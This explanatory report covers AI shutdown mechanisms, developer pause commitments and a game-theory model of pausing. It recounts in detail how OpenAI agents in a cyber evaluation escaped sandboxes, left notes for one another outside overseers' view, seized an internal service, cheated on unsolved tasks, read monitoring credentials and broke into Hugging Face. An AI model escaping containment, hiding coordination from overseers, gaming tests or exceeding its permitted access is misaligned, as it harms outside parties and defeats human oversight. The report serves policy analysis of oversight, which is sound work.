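# Shutting Down AI Systems: Developer Good Faith and Technical Enforcement

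## What does it take to shut down an AI system, and who can do it?

Shutting down an AI system means ending its computation or cutting off access to it. A shutdown relies on developer good faith when the company that built or runs the system notices a danger, decides to shut the system down, and does so. It relies on technical enforcement when a mechanism stops the system, or keeps it from running, whether or not the company cooperates. Most proposals for an AI "kill switch", the popular name for any means of stopping an AI system quickly in an emergency, combine the two.

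In 2026, shutting down AI systems went from a topic of specialist papers to a political issue. In June the US government used an export-control order to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable systems. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In July, AI agents (systems that act through software tools instead of only answering questions) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own defences stopped them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that neither stop relied on law written for stopping AI.

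### What there is to switch off

A developer makes a model in a training run, a computation that can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. The run produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. Rozenshtein explains in Lawfare in June 2026 that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them.

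Most people reach the strongest models through hosted access, where the weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents and users send requests over the internet. Some developers instead publish the weights in an open-weight release, which lets anyone download and run them.

Shutting down an AI system can mean several things. A company can end one user's session or suspend an account while the model stays available to everyone else. It can also take a hosted model offline, so that the servers stop responding to requests. The weights still exist, so the company can bring the model back. Anthropic did this on July 1, when it restored worldwide access to the public one of its two withdrawn models, nineteen days after taking it down. An operator can also stop a training run, and can usually resume it later because developers save intermediate versions.

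A halt stops an activity, such as a training run, and not just one system. It can cover one run at one company or all work on more capable models in several countries. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute meant the large kind when he spoke of an "off-switch" to a Canadian parliamentary committee. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he describes a standing technical, institutional and legal capability to impose restrictions if the political will ever exists, and explains that building it would not itself shut down AI development.

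An AI system is harder to shut down once its weights are on a machine the developer doesn't control, whether the developer published them or a thief took them. Only whoever controls that machine can stop the copy. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), the computer-security professor Nicolas Papernot says that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it computing power. But if someone used AI to spread a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, defenders would have to interrupt the copies on every device at the same time.

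### Where a stop can act, and who controls it

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the ways to stop an AI system by "intervention level", from the hardware up to the software through which the system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with technical control over the stop there, who need not be the developer. A stop at any level can be narrow or blunt. The table follows this scheme, and much of its information on who controls each level and what a stop leaves behind comes from Perez.

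| Level | Who has technical control | Narrow stop | Blunt stop | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The data-centre operator; the chip maker or a regulator, if chips needed permission to run | One chip | Every chip under the same control | Copies on other chips |
| Data centre | Its operator; the electricity utility | One server | The whole site | Equipment on backup power; copies at other sites |
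| Network | The data-centre operator or an internet provider | One address | Connections between many addresses | The computation itself, now cut off from outside |
| Model service | The company hosting the model | One session or account | The model, for every user | An agent's program, with instructions already issued |
| Agent tools | The business that deployed the agent | One password or digital key | All the access that a company's agents have | The model; messages and payments already sent |

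Physically disconnecting an AI system is easy for people in the building but much harder for anyone outside. Hall's September 2026 Scientific American article, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation: "You literally unplug a cable." Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a runaway system's electricity fast enough in an emergency. They add that in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after the grid connection failed. Cutting power or hardware also tends to disrupt other users, since the chips that run a dangerous system may also serve a hospital's records office. Papernot expects this disruption to grow as institutions automate more of their work with AI.

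A stop at a higher level can be more precise. When an AI agent is asked to send an email, its model only produces a request, and a separate program that holds the email account's password sends the message. Perez stresses that this program is conventional software, so its operator can stop it by revoking a credential or closing an account, whatever the model produces. Commercial products already work this way. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account.

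Stopping one part of an agent may not stop the rest, though. If the operator cuts off one tool, the agent's program may try again, use a different tool, or route the task through another channel. If the host stops the model, the program keeps running with the last instructions it received. Perez, who distinguishes six sites where a halt can be applied, surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that provides for a halt at several sites at once. Stopping an agent spread across several firms' machines may require one.

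### The four tasks of a shutdown

Shutting down an AI system requires somebody to detect the danger, decide to stop the system, carry out the stop and verify that it worked. CSET poses similar questions for anyone issuing an emergency order: where the incident originates, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who is responsible for that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify the result.

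Suppose a bank offers its customers a chatbot. The model runs on its developer's servers, and the bank has connected it to customer records. The chatbot then starts giving one customer's account details to another.

A customer or the bank will probably notice the leak first. Perez observes that banks, hospitals and airlines tend to encounter AI incidents before the model's provider does, but cannot inspect the model and so depend on the provider's account of it. The bank can see that data are leaking but cannot easily tell whether the fault lies in its own connection to the records or in the model. If the fault is in the model, other firms' customers are exposed as well. To find out, the bank has to trust the developer to investigate and report its findings honestly.

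The bank can also decide for itself to take down its chatbot, but the developer decides whether to stop the model for everyone. Stopping it would cost the developer revenue and annoy customers who have seen no problem. Vermeer doubts that companies would use a kill switch even where one is trivial to build, because "the incentives are just not aligned".

If the fault is local, the bank can stop the chatbot quickly by revoking its access to the records. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* similarly suggests isolating an agent that is leaking sensitive data and blocking further queries until someone has dealt with the cause. If the fault is in the model, the bank can only ask the developer to act.

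Outsiders are weakest at verifying that a system has been shut down. The bank can check that its own chatbot no longer answers, but it has no ready way to tell whether the developer is still running the faulty model for other clients or inside the company. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, obliges the parties to notify one another of risks and incidents, but Perez finds that none of these duties requires anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running. Shutting down the chatbot also cannot undo its disclosure of account details to strangers.

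So the bank can disconnect its own database without relying on anyone's good faith, but it depends on the developer's for nearly everything else. Delay makes that dependence worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats control as a matter of whether people can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention can still work. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that a developer who spots a serious problem in a rival's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. For that reason, ControlAI wants governments to have their own switches.

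### From a promise to a keep-alive signal

Arrangements for stopping AI differ in how many of the four tasks they assign to someone other than the developer. A promise alone leaves all four with the developer. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that laboratories accept outside evaluators and coordinated checkpoints on capability. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, but only their reputations bound them to it.

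A published policy is somewhat firmer because it states in advance what would make the company stop, and outsiders can compare the company's conduct with the text. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using a measurable capability as a trigger, such as autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself to other machines unaided. Reaching it would trigger a required response, such as halting development. But when the policy is the company's own, the company usually runs the tests and interprets the results, and it can rewrite the policy.

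A legal mandate adds penalties. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and a provider that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the company considerably more reason to comply, but the Commission does not control the servers. The company's own engineers still have to take the model down, and a fine comes only after they have failed to. A company might pay the fine if it expected stopping to cost more, or it might want to comply but find that it had never built the means. Even the June 2026 order, which came from a government citing national security, took effect because Anthropic itself withdrew the models. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, officials would likewise give the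 order and the developer would carry it out.

Mandates often also leave detection to the regulated firm. The EU Act requires a business using a high-risk system to suspend it when the business has reason to consider that the system presents a risk, so the firm's own judgement triggers the duty. Perez counts binding rules of any kind in only seven of the forty instruments.

Someone other than the developer can also control the shutdown. A cloud company that rents out compute can cut off a customer without that customer's agreement. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield proposes a version that needs no engineering. In her talk *Building an Off Switch for AI*, apparently from late 2023, she suggests a national register of advanced models and a law against selling, buying or giving away any model that is not on it. To stop a model, the agency running the register would remove it. Buyers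 and banks would then refuse to deal with the model to avoid penalties of their own, much as employers already check work permits. Enforcement would not depend on the developer's cooperation or a large police effort. But deregistration only removes a model from the market, so a developer could keep running it in its own laboratory.

A keep-alive design relies least on good faith, because it lets a system run only while fresh permission keeps arriving. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, describes to Hall a signal built into every data-centre chip. "Every minute, some message must come in," he says, and if it doesn't, the chip stops. Chemical plants commonly use the same principle, with safety systems that bring the process to a safe state when they lose power or signal. Nobody would have to find the AI system, reach its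 operator or persuade anyone to shut it down, because withholding the message would be enough. Chips in this form remain a proposal.

Even a keep-alive chip that worked perfectly would only stop the system, not detect that something was wrong. Perez remarks that the effectiveness of these proposals depends on who decides whether to renew the permission and on what evidence. If that evidence consists of the developer's own test results, detecting problems again depends on the developer's good faith, and that dependence is hardest to see at this stage.

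### The case against the word "switch"

Several specialists think the "kill switch" metaphor does harm. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, tells Hall that he would call a kill switch "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and that companies without the right policies in place beforehand "have no prayer". Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, calls it reductive to boil such a web of interconnected technologies down to one switch. Thierry Poibeau of the French research agency CNRS tells RTL Today that no single person controls AI as a whole. Perez objects that the metaphor makes stopping look mechanical and all-or-nothing, when in practice institutions have to settle who may stop what, on which evidence, and who is responsible for mistakes.

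These criticisms are right about AI in general and about agents with wide permissions, but they are less convincing about a model hosted on known servers, where the cable Vermeer describes physically exists. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, makes roughly the right distinction. He considers an emergency shutdown possible in theory and in practice when a centralised system is entirely under its operator's control, but thinks stopping everything would be much more difficult when programs have permission to act on other software, files and machines.

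Kahana's objection applies even when a system is easy to disconnect, because it is more about deciding to disconnect the system than about physically doing it. The bank's chatbot will keep leaking while the bank's staff work out who has the authority to disconnect it.

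## What have developers promised about stopping, and why might they keep or break the promise?

In May 2024, at a government summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a policy naming the risks it would consider intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Signing was voluntary and each company chose its own level, so the content of the promise depends on each company's policy. The companies have since rewritten their policies, some several times.

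In these policies, a company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises certain safeguards before going further. A company that promises to withhold a model agrees to keep it from customers but may still use it internally. Promising to pause means agreeing to temporarily stop training, which usually costs the company more.

### OpenAI: "halt further development"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model is Critical if it creates a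 new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for example, that could mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. At this level OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also decides when the halt ends. It first had to apply the wording in August 2026, when it found that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. It paused part of its training work and continued other Astra work under tighter security.

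OpenAI decides internally whether a model can proceed. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Senior leadership can reject the recommendation and let a model proceed against the group's advice. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

The April 2025 text also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim. OpenAI could still loosen its requirements substantially under these conditions, because a rival's safeguards are easy to exceed if it has almost none.

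OpenAI (2023) had already limited deployment and development by level of risk in the first version of the framework, published that December. In 2025 OpenAI removed autonomous replication, which it defines to include resisting shutdown, from the capabilities that trigger safeguards. It made replication a "research category" instead, saying the threat was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024, when it decided that reaching its replication threshold would prompt more evaluation but no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes the same capability as a trigger for a mandatory halt.

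OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California and EU law. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The promise covers deployment and includes no equivalent of the Critical-level halt.

### Anthropic: from an unconditional promise to a conditional one

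Anthropic's early policies went further. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old version as a commitment to pause, and it applied whatever other developers did. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations.

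Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor at this level has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

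Anthropic does not promise to delay if a close rival has weak safeguards, though it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). Its binding promises therefore apply where pausing would put it at the least competitive disadvantage, either because no rival is close behind or because its rivals are being careful too.

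At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk is acceptable. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems pose the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must both approve. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's because it takes the decision away from the executives when competition is most likely to sway them. But the board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust, as long as Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect.

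Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he thought withdrawing a promise openly was more honest than silently breaking it later. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was less forgiving, arguing that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that in the first place.

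Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, also ties safeguards to capability thresholds. In the February 2025 edition, the company said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. By early 2026, all three companies had made part of their promises depend on what their rivals did.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of its lapses under the first version of its policy. It reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed one set of tests to show the safety margin that the policy required. It judged that none of this had endangered anyone. It also changed the rules it had broken, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin. The lapses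 were small, and the company disclosed them itself, which counts in its favour. But a company that writes its own rules can easily respond to a breach by relaxing the rule, as Anthropic did here.

Outside checks have increased since then. Anthropic now commissions a roughly annual review of whether it followed its own procedures, although the reviewers don't assess whether its decisions were right. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that in November 2026 four outside organisations, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, began assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

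### The case for good faith

A developer usually knows more about its system than anyone else. It has the training records and can examine the model's internal activity. It may also be the only party that knows an unreleased model exists, in which case a regulator could not order the model shut down.

The developer can also act faster than the government. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the case looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless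 they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so stopping it should take about an hour from the first suspicion. According to Colgan and colleagues, US officials who tried to cut the power lawfully would be too slow.

A developer also does not need a legal finding to stop its own system. It can act on suspicion alone, while an official who orders a shutdown may have to defend the order in court. OpenAI reports in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold only because it could not rule out that they had. A law that required proof of danger would have allowed those models to proceed.

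Developers have selfish reasons to be careful too. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone had traced it to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A company whose system harms outsiders can expect lawsuits, and if it had ignored a threshold in its own published policy, the claimants would quote that policy against it. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them another reason to avoid a scandal.

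Staff may matter most, because skilled researchers can leave for a competitor within weeks. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom argues that OpenAI, which had already lost several senior safety staff, would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. Anthropic gives at least 200 employees its complete risk reports and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff raising safety concerns. If an executive tried to hide a bad test result, employees would know about it and be free to talk about it.

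This is a good case for trusting a developer to stop a system that is visibly misbehaving, when the pause would last days or weeks. But a developer may not know right away that its system is misbehaving. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI's monitoring at the time did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The case is also much weaker for a long halt, because competitors gain from every month that a developer is stopped.

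### The competition argument as a game

Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A simple game, the prisoner's dilemma, shows why willingness may not be enough. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position this way, and some illustrative numbers make the reasoning exact.

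Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose to pause or continue without knowing what the other will do. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, then B's, and higher payoffs are better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Continuing is better by 1 in both cases, so A continues whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way. Both continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This can happen even if neither is reckless or misunderstands the danger.

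Now suppose that both have agreed to pause and that someone checks. Let *p* be the chance of detecting a developer that continues, and *F* the penalty it then pays, in the same units as the payoffs. Continuing now costs *pF* on average. If B pauses, A does better to pause when

3 > 4 − *pF*, which means *pF* > 1.

If B continues, A does better to pause when

0 > 1 − *pF*, which again means *pF* > 1.

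Each developer prefers to pause, whatever the other does, once the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds 1. The penalty must therefore be more than 2 if the chance of detection is one in two, and more than 10 if it is one in ten. A penalty below 1 never works, even if detection is certain. If staying in the race is worth 5% of a year's turnover to a company, a fine of 3%, the rate in the EU AI Act, will not make it stop.

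The same formula covers the case for good faith, because lawsuits, lost customers and resignations are also penalties for continuing. Anyone who trusts developers to pause in effect assumes that these penalties already add up to more than 1. That is plausible for a short pause after a public incident, but less so for a secret training run, where *p* may be close to zero for everyone outside the company.

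Among other simplifications, the model assumes that continuing is safe for the developer that does it, which a developer worried about catastrophe would dispute. Suppose continuing exposes A to an expected loss of 2 if B pauses, but adds only 0.5 if B also continues, because most of the danger is there already. If B pauses, A now gets 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 0.5 by continuing. Each developer therefore wants to do whatever the other does. This is close to the reasoning in Anthropic's current policy. It means that an agreement no longer needs a penalty to prevent cheating, and only has to give each developer good evidence that the other has paused.

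Developers also meet more than once, so suppose the game repeats and each pauses only as long as the other always has. A developer that breaks the arrangement gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round, because neither pauses again. If it values each round at *d* times the one before, pausing is at least as good as breaking the arrangement when 2*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, which means *d* must be at least one third. That is not a demanding condition, but the calculation assumes that each developer can see what the other did and that no single round decides the contest. One round might decide it if AI systems took over AI research and progress accelerated sharply.

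There are also more than two developers, and some are further ahead than others. A developer with a long lead can pause for a while without losing much, while one that trails may see a rival's pause as its chance to catch up. A company can also pause only part of its work, by delaying a release or a single training run. Finally, the table includes payoffs only for the developers, although everyone else bears much of the risk of a catastrophe.

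### Coordinated pausing

An early proposal tried to change the game without waiting for a treaty. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, suggested that a dangerous test result at one developer should trigger a pause at all of them. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
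3. The other developers learn of the result and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers would stop deploying the failed model and others like it, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. That rules out open-weight releases of frontier models, so Alaga and Schuett in effect require participating developers to be able to shut their models down.

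Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. In the second, developers agree among themselves when to pause. In the third, one auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers all agree to pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. In the game, a shared auditor mainly raises *p*, because a developer can no longer keep a failed test secret, while a law mainly raises *F*. They acknowledge that without such additions, the scheme relies on developers' goodwill.

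The paper doesn't define how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, or which other models count as similar. A developer that wanted to continue could argue about either for months. Competition law is also an obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Sending the notices through an independent auditor might reduce that problem. Experts widely supported the principle of pausing at the time. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

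### "Pacing the Frontier"

By 2026 the companies themselves were making the competition argument. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause in which each developer could verify that its rivals had stopped, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should make the rules and that no single company should decide the pace.

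On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

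The statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch and 1,224 a day later. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories are a small share of staff but include many of the people who direct the research. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

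The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes two critics of the statement. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down, and the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the signatories' employers, "They could just stop." Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement understated the danger. Sinofsky is right that the companies could stop. The game explains why they might not, but the companies themselves are the main source for how much a pause would hurt them. Three weeks after the statement, OpenAI paused some of its training on its own, and Anthropic did not follow, so a leading company can evidently withstand the disadvantage for a few weeks.

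Other critics suspect that established companies want rules that will keep newcomers out, which The Next Web calls a charge rather than a proven motive. The suspicion is reasonable in general, since large firms can afford tests, audits and licences more easily than small ones, and a pause that froze every developer in place would preserve the leaders' advantage. It applies less to the statement itself, which proposes no licence or size limit. The established companies also disagree with each other. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival developers for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Whether established companies gain will depend on details that nobody has written yet, especially whether the rules apply only to the most capable models. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but this recommendation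 does not bind legislators or the company's own lobbyists.

The companies have made new promises since. Anthropic's October roadmap includes a policy on the speed of research as well as on the release of dangerous models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

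The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all frontier developers accept shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They also wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to developers that did not.

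## Have developers stopped when it mattered?

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI continued the work the first two times, and the third time it made a repair and restarted. A few weeks later it paused part of its model development over safety, which it had never done before, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September it shelved a model it had planned to release. Much of the public evidence on whether developers stop when they should comes from these few months at OpenAI.

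### From the first warning to the break-in

The agents that broke in were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. It switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, played a smaller part. OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report on August 26. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

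The first warning came earlier, during training. In mid-May, agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal software service, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet from environments where internet access was not allowed. An OpenAI team noticed both problems at about that time. More than a month later, the leaders who handled the July incident still did not know about the notes.

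On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the internal service to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

Late on July 4, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the service. Responders investigating the next day found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with the known weakness fixed, and told the vendor about the flaw. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. Shortly after midnight on July 8, agents were back on the internet through a route the repair had not covered, and later that day they set up a new message board.

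Between July 11 and July 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents posted on the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. Many of the agents' runs had also ended early on July 12, but METR does not know why, so OpenAI cannot be credited with cutting the attack short.

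Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's own alert came on July 19 at 12:03 UTC, when its monitoring tool picked up unusual activity on the company's internal systems, which agents were by then also attacking. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

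On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so during its own investigation, which had also identified OpenAI's systems. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail because it was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

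### Which of the four tasks failed

OpenAI failed most clearly at deciding to stop. On June 27 the staff had an alert, had traced it to the right evaluation and knew roughly what the agents were doing. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says critics later asked why OpenAI did not shut down the evaluation and pause training once it had discovered the message board. OpenAI has not given a full answer. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

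The June decision more likely came from an alert that looked normal than from commercial pressure. ExploitGym asks models to hack, so a responder who saw hacking could easily have concluded that the test was working. OpenAI suggests something similar when it writes that the behaviour of agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Commercial pressure is a weaker explanation because ending one evaluation would only have delayed a test result, and the on-call responders who advised against ending it had no product to launch.

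Detection also partly failed. People noticed things in May, June and early July, but nobody with authority could see the whole picture. OpenAI had software that read its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work. The software covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but it did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour after it knew what to look for. A page also only helps if somebody acts on it, and nobody did in June.

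OpenAI was able to stop the evaluation once it decided to. Its responders began ending the runs on July 19 and by the next day had blocked new ones from starting anywhere. It did less well at checking that its stops had worked. When evaluations resumed on July 7, OpenAI had closed the route it knew about without confirming that there were no others. Later that month it tried to shut down every copy of the research model's family. Staff reported this complete by July 23, but on July 29 they found a version they had missed.

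### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

OpenAI's stops after the incident varied considerably in scope. The table draws on the technical report and the company's blog posts of August 18 and August 26. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| What stopped | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | July 19–20 | Still off in late August |
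| The research model behind the break-in, and models derived from it | By July 25, apart from the version found on July 29 | OpenAI encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it |
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident | OpenAI cleared workloads to resume one at a time |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Training resumed |
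| Astra and cyber work that fell short of new security rules | From early August | Some resumed; a significant number of workloads were still waiting on August 18 |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold by August 18 | Still on hold on August 26 |

The two-week pause attracted most of the attention. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and because it had separately found that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt at that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the Astra finding on August 7.

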